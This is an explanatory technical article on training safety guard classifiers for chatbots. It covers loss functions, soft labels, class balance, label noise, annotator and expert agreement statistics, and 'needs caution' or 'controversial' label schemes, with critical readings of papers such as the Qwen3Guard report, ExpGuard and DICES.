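The prompt loss and the word loss also need weights relative to each other, and the model learns these during training:

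```
L_total = L_prompt / (2σ₁²) + L_words / (2σ₂²) + log σ₁ + log σ₂
```

A larger σ reduces the weight on a task's loss, while the log σ terms keep σ from growing without limit. The best σ² for a loss *L* is *L* itself, so a task with a loss of 0.5 gets a weight of 1 and a task with a loss of 0.1 gets a weight of 5. This prevents the task with the larger loss from dominating.

The evidence for the extra terms is modest. Islam and Surdeanu compared the full loss with a version that had neither focal loss nor δ. The full loss did better in 22 of 36 settings. It did better in 17 of the 24 settings where the training and test data came from different collections, but only 5 of the 12 where they came from the same one. Across the 18 settings that measure prompt classification, the average gain is about 0.7 points of F1, and some of the guard's scores vary by more than that between runs with different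 random seeds. The comparison also can't separate the effects of focal loss and δ, because it removes both together.

Adding word labels sometimes improves a guard model far more than changing the loss does. When the 86-million-parameter model was trained on the AEGIS2.0 dataset with prompt labels alone, its F1 on ToxicChat was 57.1. Adding word labels raised this to 67.7 with plain cross-entropy and 68.2 with the full loss. But when the same model was trained on WildGuard's data, word labels did not improve its F1 on ToxicChat.

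### Majority labels and soft labels

Suppose three annotators judge the detailed answer about cleaners and two of them call it unsafe. Most developers keep only the majority label, so *y* is 1 and the score that minimizes the loss is also 1. A *soft label* instead records the share of "unsafe" votes, so *y* is 0.67. The cross-entropy formula stays the same, and the gradient becomes *s* − 0.67, which is zero when the score *s* is 0.67. The loss is still 0.64 there because no single score can fit conflicting votes perfectly.

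Presenting the three votes as three separate examples has the same effect, because their gradients average to *s* − 0.67. But weighting the majority label by its share of the votes has a different effect, because the gradient becomes 0.67 · (*s* − 1), which is still zero only at a score of 1. The weight reduces the example's influence, but training still pushes the guard to score the text as certainly unsafe.

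*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compares these treatments on HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts in which three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. For its soft-label model, a 2–1 split between hate speech and offensive becomes 0.67 and 0.33. That model is trained with KL divergence, which differs from cross-entropy only by an amount that depends on the votes and not on the model, so the two losses have identical gradients. Another model has a separate head for each of 106 annotators, so it keeps information that vote shares discard about how each annotator tends to vote.

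*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for soft labels because the vote share is a better estimate of how people would label a text than the winning label is. That is convincing when there are many votes, but three votes give only a rough estimate. If annotators in general split evenly on a text, three of them will all agree a quarter of the time, and the soft label will then be just as wrong as the majority label.

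Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, measured the benefit of soft labels on 10,000 small images for which the full spread of human labels is known. Compared with majority labels, soft labels lowered the cross-entropy against the human votes from 0.73 to 0.51 and the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 0.070 to 0.019. Accuracy rose only from 85.7% to 86.9%. So soft labels mainly improved the model's scores on these images, and an operator who uses only the verdicts would have gained little.

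They also tested drawing one vote at random for each image before each pass through the data. The gradient is the same on average as with soft labels, but it varies from pass to pass, especially on images where people disagree. With the full set of votes, the two methods performed equally well. With only five votes per image, random draws did better, with a cross-entropy of 0.560 against 0.586 for soft labels. That comparison used five training runs, too few to be statistically secure after correcting for the number of comparisons. It is still relevant because a text with three annotators is closer to the five-vote case.

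Results on images may not carry over to safety judgements, and the results on language are less encouraging. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) studied models that detect sexism in Arabic comments. Training on soft labels or on individual annotators' labels changed which comments the models and annotators agreed on more than it changed how closely they agreed overall. The soft-label models were also poor at recognizing contested comments, beating a simple word-frequency baseline by only 0.01 to 0.08 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A guard trained on soft labels might therefore give a score of 0.67 to many texts on which annotators agree.

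### The balance of safe and unsafe examples

Cross-entropy training fits a guard model's scores to the proportions of safe and unsafe labels in the training data. If 60% of a group of very similar borderline texts are labelled unsafe, the score that minimises cross-entropy for the group is 0.60. If the developer then doubles the number of safe examples, there are 80 safe texts for every 60 unsafe ones, and that score falls to 60 / 140 = 0.43. With a threshold of 0.5, the verdict on the whole group changes from unsafe to safe, even though each text's label is the same as before.

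Doubling the number of safe examples halves the odds of "unsafe", *s* / (1 − *s*), here from 1.5 to 0.75. This lowers the logit difference *z* by log 2, or 0.69, for every text. The score changes most in the middle of the range, while a score of 0.99 falls only to 0.98. Giving safe examples twice the weight in the loss has the same effect as doubling their number.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares training on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples with training on twice as many safe examples as unsafe ones. The model trained on more safe examples was more permissive, and it labelled some borderline test items safe that the other model had labelled unsafe. Qwen then used this effect to find examples for its controversial label.

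Other developers have adjusted the balance in the opposite direction. Tan and colleagues removed safe texts at random to raise recall, though 87% of their final training set was still safe. Mistral's method of pairing one text with many questions produces far more "no" answers than "yes" answers, so *Shieldstral* duplicates each "yes" example several times and rewords the instruction and question in each copy. The rewording adds variety, and *k* copies should multiply the odds of "yes" by about *k*.

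An operator who knows about such a change can reverse it by moving the threshold. After the safe examples double, a threshold of 0.33 gives the same verdicts as 0.5 did before. The correction is exact only if the added examples resemble the safe examples already there. If a developer adds only harmless questions with alarming words, the scores should fall mostly on questions of that kind, and no single threshold can correct for such an uneven change.

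### Losses for ordered levels

Ordinary cross-entropy treats severity levels as unordered categories. Suppose the levels run from 0 to 4, the correct level is 4, and a guard gives it a probability of 0.2. The loss is 1.61 whether the guard puts the other 0.8 on level 3, which is nearly right, or on level 0, which would pass very harmful text as harmless.

A loss that respects order can instead compare the prediction with the label at every boundary between levels. The probability that the text lies above a boundary is the sum of the guard's probabilities for the levels above it. The *ranked probability score* squares the error in this probability at each boundary and adds the squares. If the 0.8 lies on level 3, the prediction matches the label at the three lower boundaries and gives 0.2 instead of 1 at the top one, so the score is 0.8² = 0.64. If the 0.8 lies on level 0, the error is 0.8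 at all four boundaries, so the score is 4 × 0.64 = 2.56.

| Loss when the correct level is 4 and has probability 0.2 | Other 0.8 on level 3 | Other 0.8 on level 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Ranked probability score | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| Binary cross-entropy summed over boundaries | 1.61 | 6.44 |
| Average distance from the correct level | 0.80 | 3.20 |

The last row is the simplest *distance-weighted loss*, which multiplies each wrong level's probability by its distance from the correct level. Its serious drawback is that it trains the guard to be overconfident when annotators disagree. If 60% of similar texts are labelled level 4 and 40% level 3, the average loss is smallest when the guard assigns level 4 a probability of 1. The other three losses are smallest when the guard assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so its scores remain useful.

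Ordinary cross-entropy training would therefore also produce the right probabilities given enough data and a flexible enough model, even though it does not use the order of the levels. An ordinal loss should help most when some levels have few examples, because with that loss a text labelled 4 also helps the model learn the boundary between levels 1 and 2.

#### Cumulative models

A *cumulative link model* builds the order of the grades into the model's output. The network computes a single risk score *r* for the text and learns a set of increasing cut-offs, one for each boundary between grades. To get the probability that the text lies above a boundary, the model subtracts that cut-off from *r* and applies the logistic function. *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety* (2026) uses a loss of this type, CORAL, for questionnaire scores of depression and anxiety severity. The loss adds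 up the binary cross-entropy over all the boundaries, so one model learns to predict both whether a case is at least moderate and whether it is severe.

Wang and colleagues used the same idea in their guard, which has five levels numbered 1 to 5. Suppose a request has *r* = 1.0 and the four cut-offs are −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. The probabilities of lying above each boundary are 0.95, 0.82, 0.62 and 0.27. Subtracting neighbouring values gives the probability of each level:

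| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

The guard reports level 4, the most probable level. It also converts the average level, 3.66, into a risk score of 67 on a scale from 0 to 100.

The team worried that exact labels would make the guard overconfident, since neighbouring levels are hard to tell apart, so they spread each label over nearby levels in a bell curve. With a width of 0.5, for example, a text labelled 4 has a target of 0.79 on level 4 and 0.11 on each of levels 3 and 5. The loss is the average binary cross-entropy over the four boundaries, measured against these softened targets.

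Wang and colleagues compared this loss with simpler training methods at three model sizes. Moving from two labels to five helped most. Reading out a continuous score helped further, and the softened ordinal loss did best at every size. But the comparison used F1 on eleven safe-or-unsafe tasks, so it doesn't show whether the ordinal loss prevents large errors in the predicted level. The finished 8-billion-parameter guard chose the exact level for 71.5% of the team's test items and came within one level for 96.6%.

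For requests and responses, the team derived these levels from the verdicts of three existing guards. Level 1 means that all three classified the text as safe, level 5 means that all three classified it as unsafe, and the levels in between mean that their verdicts differed. The scale is therefore closer to a score than to a measure of severity, and good results on it are only indirect evidence that an ordinal loss would help with true severity levels.

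LionGuard 2's levels are closer to severity. For hateful content, level 1 covers discriminatory statements and level 2 covers hate speech. For most harm categories, the guard outputs the probability that the text reaches at least level 1 and the probability that it reaches level 2. Tan and colleagues trained both outputs with binary cross-entropy. Reaching level 2 implies reaching level 1, so the second probability should never exceed the first. A single *r* with ordered cut-offs would guarantee this, but two separate outputs don't. Their architecture experiments compared text encoders and larger guards but didn't compare ordinal outputs with ordinary ones, so they don't show how much the ordinal design contributes.

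### What wrong labels do

Some labels are mistakes, and their effect depends on whether they are equally common in both classes. If annotators flip 10% of all labels at random, the best score for a clearly unsafe text is 0.90 instead of 1, and for a clearly safe text it is 0.10 instead of 0. A best score of 0.5 doesn't change. All other scores move closer to 0.5 without crossing it, so a threshold of 0.5 gives the same verdicts as before.

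One-sided labeling mistakes do more damage. Suppose annotators miss 20% of unsafe texts and never flag a safe one. In a borderline group that should score 0.60, only 48% of texts will then be labeled unsafe, and the guard will learn to pass the group. More data labeled the same way won't help, because the guard is fitting the labels correctly.

Wrong labels also have a large influence on individual training steps. If a guard gives an unsafe text a score of 0.98 and the label is correct, the gradient is −0.02. If someone has wrongly labelled the text safe, the gradient is 0.98, as strong as the combined effect of 49 correct labels on similar texts. A large model trained for long enough can memorize the wrong labels. Focal loss makes this worse because a wrong label looks like a difficult example. Islam and Surdeanu's rule that δ is 0 for words used against their usual pattern limits this,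 but it also withholds the extra weight from correctly labelled exceptions.

Random errors in the labels can still partly cancel out. Wang and colleagues asked five people to rate 600 items on the five-level scale. The original labels matched the most common human rating on 52.5% of items, while the trained guard's predictions matched it on 59.8%. This is probably because the guard learned from many similar texts, so mistakes on some offset mistakes on others.

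#### Removing doubtful labels

The simplest remedy is to remove examples whose labels look wrong. Mistral had a language model check the labels in the public datasets it used, and removed examples where the model disagreed with the label. Tan and colleagues had three language models label their texts and discarded any text without a consensus. They report that this worked better than majority voting, whether or not the vote share was used as a weight.

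This filtering removes ambiguous texts as well as mislabelled ones, because labellers disagree about both. A guard trained only on clear cases has no examples near the boundary, and its scores for borderline texts may be too confident. Wang and colleagues discarded images on which two models disagreed, but they kept disputed requests and responses and assigned them to the middle levels of their scale.

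Developers can also drop a doubtful label and keep the example. To get word labels, Islam and Surdeanu asked a language model why each prompt was safe and, separately, why it was unsafe. They kept the word labels only if the model accepted the true premise and rejected the false one. Otherwise, they trained the guard on the prompt's label alone.

Some apparent mistakes come from datasets that follow different policies. If half the datasets label a borderline text unsafe and half label it safe, the best single score is 0.5, which suits neither policy. Mistral's training examples therefore include an instruction that can set a strict, moderate or lenient standard, depending on the dataset. The guard can then learn to give the same text a high score under one instruction and a low score under another.

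#### Relabelling with a teacher model

*Distillation* replaces doubtful labels with the predictions of another model, the teacher. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes how Qwen split its training data in half, trained models on one half and used them to correct the labels in the other, with a 32-billion-parameter model as the teacher. The split matters because a model that has memorized a wrong label will repeat it.

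For the 4-billion-parameter guard, distillation raised the average F1 on English prompts by 0.47 points in strict mode, which counts controversial content as unsafe, and by 1.10 points in loose mode, which counts it as safe. On responses, the gains were 0.50 points in strict mode and 0.76 in loose mode. The strict-mode gain on prompts comes entirely from ToxicChat, one of the seven prompt sets, where F1 rose by 3.3 points. The small gains and losses on the other six cancel out. The loose-mode gain on prompts is more convincing because F1 rose on all seven sets.

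Training on separate halves helps only with errors that differ between the halves. If the original labels mark the same kind of harm as safe in both halves, a teacher trained on either one will learn to do the same, and the relabelled data will contain the error more consistently.

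## Who supplies the labels, and how far do experts agree?

A guard learns the judgement of whoever labelled its training data, including any mistakes. Developers call the label they treat as correct the *ground truth*. They get these labels from crowd workers, annotators trained on a safety policy, specialists in a field, or language models.

Crowd workers, members of the public paid to judge texts online, would probably notice that the detailed answer about household cleaners explains how to make toxic gas. An annotator trained on the policy would know whether its rules cover household products. A chemist could tell whether the amounts in the answer would injure anyone. A language model can apply written instructions to a million such answers cheaply, but developers need human labels to check how well it does this.

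The phrase "expert label" is ambiguous because the expert may know the policy or the field, such as chemistry, but not necessarily both.

### Labels at second hand

In 2023, Meta's own staff labelled the data for Llama Guard. Training sets soon became too large for this method. WildGuard's training set, from 2024, has 48,783 standalone prompts and 37,976 prompts with responses. According to Choi and colleagues, only 1,888 of these samples came from real conversations with chatbots and 9,491 from human writers, so the remaining 87% or so must be largely synthetic. People still labelled the test set, with several annotators independently labelling each of its 1,725 prompt-response pairs for harm and refusal. Other guards of the period learned directly from a larger model's labels. GPT-4, for example, labelled the training data for the classifiers that accompany the HarmBench test set.

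The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a process with more steps. Its training set has 1.19 million samples, some with human labels and some synthetic. The team collected seed prompts for each kind of harm and had language models write more like them. Some came in pairs, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard wouldn't learn to treat "make" as a sign of danger. For unsafe responses, the team used models without safety training, because models with it rarely wrote any.

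Several Qwen models then labelled the unlabelled samples. The team used a small hand-labelled set to guide how it combined the models' answers into a vote, which reached an F1 above 0.9 on a human-annotated validation set. A model also translated the original samples into 15 more languages. So for most of the training data, human judgement enters only through the small sets that the team used to design and check the vote.

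An F1 of 0.9 still allows many wrong labels at this scale. If the vote labelled all 1.19 million samples, half of them were unsafe, and precision and recall were both 0.9, the vote would miss about 60,000 unsafe samples and wrongly flag about as many safe ones. The later distillation should remove some of these errors, but probably not the human annotators' own mistakes, since the team judged the vote by how well it matched the annotators' labels. The F1 is also hard to interpret without knowing how often two people would agree on the same samples.

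### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. This share is misleading when one label is much more common than the other.

| | Rater 2: unsafe | Rater 2: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: unsafe | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Rater 1: safe | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90% of the answers. But if each had flagged answers at random, at the same rates as in the table, both would have said "unsafe" 0.20 × 0.10 = 2% of the time and "safe" 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% of the time. They would have agreed on 74% by chance. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining 26% they achieved:

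```
kappa = (0.90 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.62
```

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

*Fleiss's kappa* also works for more than two raters. It uses the share of rater pairs that agree and calculates chance agreement from all raters' labels combined. Here 30 of the 200 labels are "unsafe", so chance agreement is 0.15² + 0.85² = 0.745 and kappa is 0.61.

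*Krippendorff's alpha* instead compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. The raters disagree on 10% of answers, and two labels drawn at random from the 200 would differ 25.6% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.10 / 0.256 = 0.61. Alpha also works when some raters skip items. On a severity scale, it can weight a disagreement between levels 1 and 5 more heavily than one between levels 1 and 2.

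*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) uses a common convention under which an alpha of 0.80 is good and data with an alpha below 0.67 are too unreliable to support conclusions. These statistics depend on the mix of items, so such cut-offs need care. If about half the answers were unsafe, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.80.

The three numbers also don't show which way the raters disagree. In the table, Rater 1 flagged every answer that Rater 2 flagged, plus ten more. Rater 1 seems to have applied a stricter standard, and such one-sided differences affect training more than random ones.

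### ExpGuard: a partial check by specialists

General annotators, and the models that imitate them, can miss harm in technical language. Choi and colleagues give the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the user is asking for help misrepresenting what assets are worth.

To build a guard for finance, medicine and law, one team collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless prompts around them. Three models from different developers (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max) then labelled each sample with one of 13 harm categories or as harmless. The team kept a sample only if at least two models chose the same category, so it dropped any sample that all three labelled harmful but put in different categories.

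All three models agreed on 64% of the specialised prompts, and the team discarded the 5% on which no two agreed. All three agreed on 76% of the financial prompts and 69% of the legal ones, but only about half of the medical ones. The team discarded 8% of the medical prompts and 2% of the financial ones.

The test set has 2,275 prompts, 1,188 of them with responses. Experts checked only the 964-item financial part, although the team describes the whole set as annotated by experts. The experts were three bank employees who also co-wrote the paper. Each saw the models' label beside the item, marked the item "safe" or "unsafe", and then compared decisions with the other two. The final label was the one at least two of them chose. Cohen's kappa between the models' labels and the experts' was 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for responses.

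These values probably overstate how well the models would match independent experts, because people who see a suggested label tend to accept it. They also don't show how much the three experts agreed before discussing their labels. Choi and colleagues take the result as support for the medical and legal labels as well. That is doubtful, because the experts checked the field where the models agreed most. The models agreed least on the medical labels, which nobody with medical training checked.

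The table shows F1 on this test set for ExpGuard and some earlier guards. Aegis-Guard Defensive is a version of Llama Guard with further training and a strict policy.

| Guard | All prompts | All responses | Medical responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 93.3 | 92.7 | 86.2 |
| WildGuard | 84.4 | 77.4 | 62.8 |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 82.9 | 87.2 | 78.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.1 | 84.2 | 81.9 |
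| Llama Guard | 59.3 | 46.5 | 23.7 |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion parameters) | 17.3 | 9.3 | 20.7 |
| Azure's moderation service | 14.1 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The scores near zero are weak evidence about expertise, because a classifier can score low on requests that its categories don't cover. For example, a request for help with tax evasion falls outside the categories of OpenAI's service.

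ExpGuard also has an advantage over every other guard in the table, because the same three models labelled its training data and the test set. It may have learned how those models tend to label, as well as some finance and medicine. When the team retrained it without the specialised data, its F1 on prompts fell to 85.3, close to WildGuard's. On responses it fell only to 92.0, so most of its lead there must come from something other than that data. On public test sets, ExpGuard and WildGuard are nearly equal, averaging 85.7 and 84.2 on prompts and 78.5 and 78.8 on responses.

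### Crowds and policy experts

Most labelling projects use three to five raters per item, which is too few to show how opinion divides. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 Americans of different ages and ethnic groups to judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy, and the team counted a "yes" to any of them as a vote for "unsafe". The team dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Of the remaining votes, about 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

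When raters are this divided, a small panel's label depends heavily on who is on it. If 40% of all raters would call a conversation unsafe, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will call it unsafe 35% of the time.

Agreement also differed between ethnic groups, though which group agreed most depends on the measure. Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did on a chance-corrected statistic. When agreement was measured by the share of raters who chose the most popular answer, it was highest among White raters and lowest among multiracial raters. There were only 22 Latine and 13 multiracial raters. Greater agreement within a group doesn't mean that the group is stricter or more lenient than others.

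The gap was larger and clearer between the crowd and Google's in-house experts, who write the guidelines for raters and oversee safety evaluations. One expert labelled each conversation, and a pool of five verified the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of conversations. In 30% of all conversations only the expert label was "unsafe", and in 4% only the crowd's was. A guard trained on the crowd's majority labels would therefore be much more lenient than one trained on the experts' labels.

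The crowd may have missed violations obvious to someone who knows the policy well. The policy may also be stricter than public opinion, since it covers things many people wouldn't call unsafe, such as taking sides on a controversial topic or promoting a brand. The experts' labels are the better target if the guard is meant to enforce the company's policy, and the crowd's are better if it is meant to predict what users would find harmful. Aroyo and colleagues argue that the variety in the crowd's labels is worth preserving, but concede that they cannot yet reliably separate sincere differences of opinion from careless work.

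### How far clinicians agree

Mental health is a hard test of expert labels. A bad answer to someone at risk of suicide can contribute to a death, and clinicians have professional guidelines for such situations.

Jafari and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that four language models gave to invented messages about depression, psychosis, addiction and other conditions. After a 90-minute session to practise and discuss the rating scales, the psychiatrists independently rated each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, the severity of potential harm, and boundaries (how clearly the answer states the limits of an AI system).

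The main statistic was the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the raters or error. It ranged from 0.09 for boundaries to 0.30 for active listening, and values below 0.40 count as poor. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20, which means the raters agreed less than they would by chance.

The interviews that followed help explain that result. Psychiatrists A and C each applied a consistent rule, but their rules differed. C gave high marks for boundaries only if the answer reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Few answers did, so C gave 92% of the answers a 2. A was satisfied if an answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 answers that A rated 4, C rated 163 a 2.

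The low reliability statistics for harm are weaker evidence of disagreement than they appear. Jafari and colleagues describe every scale as running from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), but they read C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 on the two harm scales as signs that C saw more danger than the others. If the scales do run from worst to best, C saw less. Either way, C's ratings sit close to one end of the scale, and when answers receive similar ratings, there is little variation between them for the statistic to measure. Across all factors, the three ratings were typically about half a point from their average. The raters could therefore have broadly agreed that most answers were safe, even though reliability on the harm scales was low.

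The paper also claims that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, but its figures show slightly more disagreement about answers that might reinforce hallucinations. The average deviation was 0.602 points for those answers and 0.598 for suicide. The lowest was 0.461, for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, so the difference between topics is small, though statistically significant.

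#### Agreement under a detailed rubric

Clinicians can agree much better than this. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested VERA-MH, a method for checking how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Six clinicians from Spring Health, which developed VERA-MH, rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. They judged five aspects, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and whether it guided the user to human help. They gave each aspect one of four ratings: best practice, suboptimal but low potential for harm, high potential for harm, or not relevant.

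Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77. All three clinicians gave the same rating in 75% of cases, and all but one of the remaining cases split two to one. The clinicians had trained together and used a form with 30 specific items instead of rating their overall impression on a five-point scale.

In an earlier round, reported in the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), 15 clinicians rated an older set of conversations, and their ratings matched only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the aspect being rated. The two rounds differed in their raters and conversations as well as their procedure, but the higher agreement in the later round suggests that much of the early disagreement came from unclear instructions.

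Even with the detailed form, the most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. The scoring rule probably explains this, because one serious fault puts the whole aspect in the worst class. If only one of two clinicians notices that the chatbot never gave a crisis number, their ratings can end up at opposite ends.

Bentley and colleagues also had language models fill in the same form. GPT-4o agreed closely with the clinicians' majority (alpha 0.81), but the four models tested found only 77% to 85% of the cases that the clinicians had placed in the worst class. A developer who trained on such labels would miss up to 23% of the most important examples. The models had still improved since the earlier round, when the model judge rated 88% of the chatbot behaviour as best practice and the clinicians rated 46% that way.

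For *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked with 12 clinicians to write scenarios about teenagers and develop 22 safety criteria, which they refined over 11 rounds of review and practice scoring. A language model then applied the criteria to 32,555 simulated conversations.

Spring Health's clinicians may have agreed more than the three psychiatrists partly because they work for the same company. Spring Health was also testing its own product, and no other group of clinicians has repeated the study yet.

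### Error, missing context or different values

Developers usually treat disagreement as error. They assume that an answer is either safe or unsafe under the policy, and that some raters get it wrong because they are tired or have misread the instructions. The best evidence for this view is the improvement between the two VERA-MH rounds and the 19 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues had to drop. If error explains all the disagreement, the target should be a single label. The developer can write clearer instructions, remove careless raters and take a majority vote, and adding raters will bring the vote closer to the truth.

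But a rubric can also produce agreement by settling a disputed question in advance. The VERA-MH rubric rates a chatbot that never mentions being an AI as suboptimal with low potential for harm. Psychiatrists A and C disagreed on this point, but both could have followed the rubric and given the same rating without changing their minds. High agreement under a rubric shows that clinicians can apply its rules consistently, but not that the rules are right.

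Raters may also disagree because the text leaves out information they need. The question about mixing cleaners might come from a school caretaker or from someone who has just described a quarrel with a neighbour. A rater who sees only the question has to guess who is asking. Clinicians normally rely on a patient's history, manner and circumstances. Psychiatrist C pointed out that the same answer carries different risks for an isolated user and for one with people to turn to.

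If raters disagree because they lack context, they should agree more once they have it. Labels should then be based on the context the guard will have in use, such as the earlier conversation or the app's purpose. When the guard will never have the missing context, a soft label is the better target, because the right score is the probability that the answer does harm across all the people who might receive it. Raters' votes estimate that probability only roughly, because they depend on which users the raters imagine.

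But context is unlikely to remove all disagreement. Spring Health's clinicians read whole conversations instead of single answers and still disagreed on a quarter of their ratings. Jafari and colleagues also cite trials of the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, in which clinicians diagnosed real patients and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the disorder.

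The remaining possibility is that raters understand the text and the situation in the same way but hold different values. The evidence for this is that their disagreements are consistent. Careless raters should err in both directions and contradict themselves when they see an item again, but C gave a 2 to 96% of the items that A rated 4 and could explain why. Adding raters would measure such a split more precisely but would not remove it.

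Averaging A's 4 and C's 2 gives a 3, which represents neither psychiatrist's standard. A majority vote adopts whichever view has more supporters on the panel. A soft label records how large the split is, but a guard trained on it still gives one score, and an operator can't tell from a score of 0.5 which standard the answer fails. Jafari and colleagues therefore recommend training methods that preserve the experts' separate judgements.

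A guard that has to pass or block an answer still needs a decision. The operator can decide in the written policy whether a chatbot must remind users that it is an AI, then ask annotators to apply that rule even if they disagree with it. A developer who serves many operators can instead keep a separate label for each standard and let each operator choose. Both approaches need labels that record which standard the annotator applied, and "safe" or "unsafe" alone doesn't record it.

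## What does a third label between safe and unsafe add?

An annotator with two labels has to call every text safe or unsafe, including texts that one operator would allow and another would block. A third label can mark those texts so that each operator can decide how to treat them. But developers then have to define and label another class and train the model on it. The third label is therefore worth adding only if it works better than the simpler option of keeping two labels and letting each operator adjust the threshold for unsafe.

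### Aegis and "needs caution"

In *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA introduced a "needs caution" label for ambiguous conversations. They didn't want annotators to have to call these conversations unsafe, because a guard trained on such labels would block the user. At least three of the project's 12 annotators labelled each conversation, and they agreed about 74% of the time. Of the 1,199 test conversations, 148 (about one in eight) have the new label.

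The team then trained Llama Guard further on 11,000 examples to make two guards. They counted "needs caution" as unsafe for the defensive guard and as safe for the permissive one. Both guards still give a binary verdict, and the third label exists only in the training data. An operator chooses a policy by choosing a guard.

The table shows F1 on three test sets, with the area under the precision-recall curve in brackets.

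| Guard | OpenAI's moderation data | ToxicChat | Aegis test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama Guard | 0.76 (0.845) | 0.58 (0.664) | 0.62 (0.930) |
| Defensive | 0.68 (0.844) | 0.64 (0.699) | 0.85 (0.941) |
| Permissive | 0.77 (0.847) | 0.68 (0.703) | 0.76 (0.941) |

The two new guards differ by as much as 0.09 in F1, but their areas under the curve are almost identical. Since the area doesn't depend on any one threshold, the two guards seem to rank texts about equally well and to differ mainly in their thresholds. An operator with either guard could probably have got most of the other's F1 by moving the threshold. The original Llama Guard's results on the Aegis test set also fit this explanation. Its area is high, at 0.930, so its low F1 of 0.62 must come mostly from a threshold that doesn't suit the Aegis policy.

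### Writing down the disputed rule

"Needs caution" records that a conversation is ambiguous, but not why. In *ShieldLM*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label chatbot responses as safe, unsafe or controversial. To record why a response was controversial, the annotator also wrote a strict rule that would make it unsafe and a loose rule that would make it safe.

Suppose a user expresses a prejudiced opinion and the chatbot changes the subject. A strict rule might require the chatbot to correct the prejudice, while a loose rule might only forbid agreeing with it. The guard reads the operator's rules along with the conversation, and the team trained it to answer "unsafe" under the strict rule and "safe" under the loose one. They added unrelated rules to about half of the training examples so that the guard would learn to find the rule that applies.

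Such cases may be common. Before building the guard, Zhang and colleagues examined 50 responses on which GPT-4 disagreed with the human label, and judged 42% of them controversial.

This approach would work for the two psychiatrists' disagreement about whether a chatbot must remind users that it is an AI, because each psychiatrist's standard would become a written rule. But someone has to write two rules for every disputed case, and only 2,297 of the 13,252 training examples have a rule attached.

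### What Qwen3Guard means by "controversial"

The generative version of Qwen3Guard labels content as safe, controversial or unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* defines unsafe content as harmful in most settings and safe content as harmless in most settings. Content is controversial if its harmfulness depends on the context or would be judged differently in different applications.

The guard's instructions define the label more narrowly, with separate definitions for prompts and responses. A controversial prompt contains nothing prohibited, but someone could misinterpret it or use it to get unsafe content. A controversial response is not explicitly harmful, but could be risky or offensive in some contexts or for some audiences. The question about which household cleaners are dangerous to mix fits the prompt definition well, since a few people who ask it might misuse the answer.

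The Qwen team also calls the three labels severity levels, which is misleading. Severity is how much harm a text could do, whereas "controversial" describes how much policies agree about it. The question about cleaners is controversial, and it could lead to a serious injury if misused. Calling someone an idiot does little harm, but the guard could reasonably label it unsafe because Qwen's policy lists insults as unethical. Qwen's labels could therefore rank the insult as more severe than the question about cleaners, even though the question could do more harm.

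The three labels are ordered by how many policies would forbid the content. Most would forbid unsafe content, some controversial content and few safe content. But an operator who takes "controversial" to mean "mildly harmful" and allows all of it could let through some of the most dangerous requests the guard receives.

### How Qwen produces the label

Controversial examples were scarce in both the human-labelled and the synthetic data. The Qwen team therefore created the label from disagreements between models:

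1. Split the training data into two equal halves, A and B.
2. Train two models on half A, one with a larger share of safe examples and the other with a larger share of unsafe ones.
3. Have both models label half B. Where they agree, the text gets their shared label, and where they conflict, it becomes controversial.
4. Repeat the process with the halves swapped.

Neither model labels its own training data, as in the later distillation. If they did, their labels would conflict less often and they would miss many borderline texts.

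The report is inconsistent about how the strict and loose models were trained. In the team's experiment on class balance, extra safe examples made a model more permissive. But the report then describes the *strict* model, which tends to answer "unsafe", as trained with extra safe examples, and the loose model as trained with extra unsafe ones. The names in the second description are probably swapped. The swap wouldn't change the labels, because an example counts as controversial when the two models disagree, whichever one labels it "unsafe".

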